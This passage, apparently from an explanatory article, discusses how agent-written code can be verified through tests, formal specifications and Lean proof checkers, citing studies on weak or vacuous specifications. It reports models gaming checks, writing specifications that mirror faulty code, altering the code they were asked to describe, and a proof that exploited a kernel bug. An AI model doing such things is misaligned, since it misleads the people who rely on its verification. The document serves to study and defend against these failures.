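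The shop has no conformance suite, but it may have records of past orders and fees. These records show what customers paid, which may differ from what they owed. Overcharged customers tend to complain, but those who wrongly get free shipping probably won't, so a lack of complaints about a fee of 0 is little evidence that the fee was right. The orders are still useful as test inputs, because they show which discounts and vouchers real customers combine.

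### Qualities that no program can check

An agent may neglect anything its tests don't measure. Carlini's compiler could build Linux, but the code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's output with all optimisations switched off. Regehr speculates that it would probably have helped to count the instructions that the compiled programs execute and give the agents GCC's unoptimised output as a baseline.

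Regehr recommends combining checks so that each rules out easy ways to pass the others. He had asked Codex to write functions that a compiler uses to work out facts about a program's values, such as which binary digits are always zero. One tool checked that a function's results were never false, but a function could pass that check by returning no information. Another tool measured how much information the results gave, and a function could score well on that by returning false results. With both tools, Codex wrote better functions than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's research.

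Regehr knows of no good automatic oracle for whether code is well organised and easy to maintain. Needless complexity is also hard to detect. For example, one agent added an elaborate system for coordinating parallel work to a program that did only one thing at a time. A person has to look at a user interface to judge whether it is polished. Random testing finds many security faults but can miss others, such as misuse of an encryption library. Regehr therefore concluded in March 2026 that agents' code was generally unsuitable where these qualities mattered.

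### How a small program can check a long proof

A formal specification states what a program must do in a language precise enough for a computer to use. In the programming language Dafny, for example, a programmer can give a function a postcondition, a condition that its result must satisfy. A verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for every permitted input, rather than checking only a sample of inputs, which could miss a fault.

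An agent can write the proof without anyone having to trust the agent. Checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it may be very hard, because each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof system Lean accepts a proof only after a small component called the kernel has checked it, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Since the kernel may have a bug, Lean's developers also recommend checking proofs with separately written programs.

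This precaution failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old copy of the independent checker nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the bug report.

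Lawrence Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) questions the value of independent checkers because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof system's own kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler that builds con-leche could still have a bug. For that reason, there is a second version in another programming language. Breitner, who supervised the work, has not yet seen an agent exploit a kernel bug without being asked to. For agent-written software, a badly chosen condition is a more likely problem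 than a faulty checker.

### Proving the wrong condition

Suppose the shop's agent writes a postcondition for its function, and a tool proves that the function satisfies it. The table shows which of three programs would satisfy each of four possible postconditions.

| Postcondition | Correct program | Agent's, which ignores discounts | Always charges 5 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | Proved | Proved | Proved |
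| The fee is 0 or 5 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| The fee is 0 if the subtotal is at least 50, otherwise 5 | Fails | Proved | Fails |
| The fee is 0 if the discounted total is at least 50, otherwise 5 | Proved | Fails | Fails |

The first postcondition is vacuous because every program satisfies it. The second is weak because it excludes some wrong fees but doesn't determine the right one. The third is precise but comes from the agent's misreading. The faulty program can be completely proved against it, and the correct program fails it, just as it failed the agent's wrong test.

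A weak condition can look convincing if it has a good name. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition is called "MaxCorrect" but requires only that the result not be negative. The function returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], and the verifier accepts it.

People sometimes write a partial condition on purpose. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote one for a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The buggy function should list the rearrangements of a list in which no element keeps its place, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original, so it accepted [1, 0] as a rearrangement of [1, 0]. The project's tests had missed this. Their condition requires every accepted rearrangement to move every element, which the faulty code violates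 and the developers' fix satisfies. A function that accepts nothing would also satisfy it, but the researchers wanted only to catch this bug.

They wrote conditions, with a median length of 28 lines, for six such bugs. These came from about twenty attempts, and they left out some that relied on assumptions that didn't hold elsewhere in the project. They also knew about each bug before writing its condition, whereas an agent's owner usually doesn't.

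### The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement

Proof works best when people have agreed on the statement before anyone looks for a proof. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ. It fits on one line:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

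The proof has 17 million lines, but nobody had to read them to know that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after establishing four things:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
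3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several independent checkers.

Computers did nearly all the work for the last three points. The first needed people, who wrote the formal statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes their project. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the formal statement to make it easier to prove.

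A proof could also depend on an extra assumption hidden in its millions of lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) rules this out by listing the main theorems' assumptions, which are only Lean's three standard axioms. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) repeats the machine checks and links to an explanation of why the Lean theorems match the hypotheses as mathematicians know them.

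Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert can spot this error in two lines, and Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it.

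Longer statements are much harder to check. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Xena also discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

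Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system translating a written argument into Lean may change its meaning so that Lean accepts it. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow doesn't follow the written proof. The theorem stated in Lean is still proved. For a program, it rarely matters whether a formal proof follows someone's written argument, but it matters a great deal whether the condition being proved has kept its meaning.

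Ordinary software lacks the shared vocabulary that mathematicians have built. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's Mathlib library contains over 100,000 definitions by more than 700 contributors. No library defines what the shop means by an order total, so somebody has to write that definition for the project. If the builder writes it, the proof checks the code only against the builder's own interpretation.

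### How often agents write weak specifications

Models have become good at writing programs and proving that they meet conditions other people supply. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference.

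Amrollahi and colleagues had models write Lean programs and then try to prove them correct. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 29 of 189 programs correct. Another 113 passed their tests, but the model could neither prove nor disprove their correctness in 50 attempts each way. The researchers accept that most of these 113 were probably right. These figures predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so current models can probably do much better.

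Models are less reliable when they also have to write the conditions. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny still checked some things about these programs, such as whether they finish, but not whether their answers were right. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model may have copied its form.

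In the researchers' own system, an agent writes a separate specification, and each program's postcondition must refer to it. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. A mistake in translation or in the tests could explain some of those failures. But the specifications were often inadequate even when the programs were right. On the second benchmark, only 41% of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests also passed a further set of checks, including whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

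Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, found similar problems in 14,936 verified specifications for Java methods:

- 22.7% had no postcondition.
- In 5.6%, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe.
- Only 35.6% both accepted most correct results and rejected most wrong ones.

One of the methods switches letters between lowercase and uppercase. The model's postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. Several of the six models in the study were old or small, which probably lowered the scores.

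When the researchers gave Codex and Claude Code feedback on which conditions were too weak or too strong, the agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks. But that feedback relied on a reference program's correct outputs for each task. A tool that grades specifications this way also needs an outside oracle, so on its own it can't show the shop's agent that its definition of the total is wrong.

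Specifications can also repeat the mistakes in faulty code, as tests do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. When a verifier accepted an incorrect program, the specification more often repeated the program's mistake than was too weak to rule it out. For GPT-5.4-mini, there were 17 cases of the first kind and 12 of the second in one set of results, and 21 and 13 in another. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a valid specification that matched the original requirement.

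### What to ask the owner

A formal specification needs a reader who understands the language it is written in. To check their automatic score, Misu and colleagues had two doctoral students, each with seven years of Java experience, rate 100 specifications. Before discussing their ratings, the students largely agreed on which specifications were adequate (κ = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The automatic score matched their final judgement for only 67 of the 100, so it couldn't replace them.

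The shop's owner can't read Lean but knows what a customer should pay, so the owner can check a few specific orders. Choosing those orders well saves the owner a lot of time, because the 60-euro order alone would expose the agent's misreading. Among random orders at 20% off, 13 in 100 expose it, so the owner would have to work out 22 fees to have a 95% chance of catching the mistake.

A tool can find such orders by comparing programs from several agents and asking the owner only about inputs on which they disagree. Suppose the agents are unsure whether discounts, gift vouchers and gift wrapping count towards the total. Two possibilities for each give 2³ = 8 rules, but the owner can identify the right one with three answers. The tool won't ask about a clause that every agent has overlooked, so it is safer to request at least one example for each clause of the specification, even when the agents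 find nothing unclear.

How the agent asks can also influence the owner's answer. If it shows the owner a list of orders with the fees already filled in and asks for approval, free shipping on a 60-euro order may look right. Under Myers's rule, the owner should give the expected fee before seeing the program's answer.

For larger projects, people need to do more than answer a few questions. Carlini's agents wrote the compiler without supervision, but Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the environment that kept them on track. He also watched for their mistakes and designed new tests in response. Amrollahi and colleagues want experts to review the formal specifications in coding benchmarks, and argue that the effort is acceptable because the same specification can be reused for every later model. Even for the shop's single shipping function, the owner's examples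 can be reused to check every future change, as long as the rule stays the same.

The owner's answers can also correct the specification. When asked about a 60-euro order with a 15-euro gift voucher, the owner may say that shipping should be free, even though the specification treats vouchers as discounts. A proof based on the specification would have confirmed a 5-euro fee.
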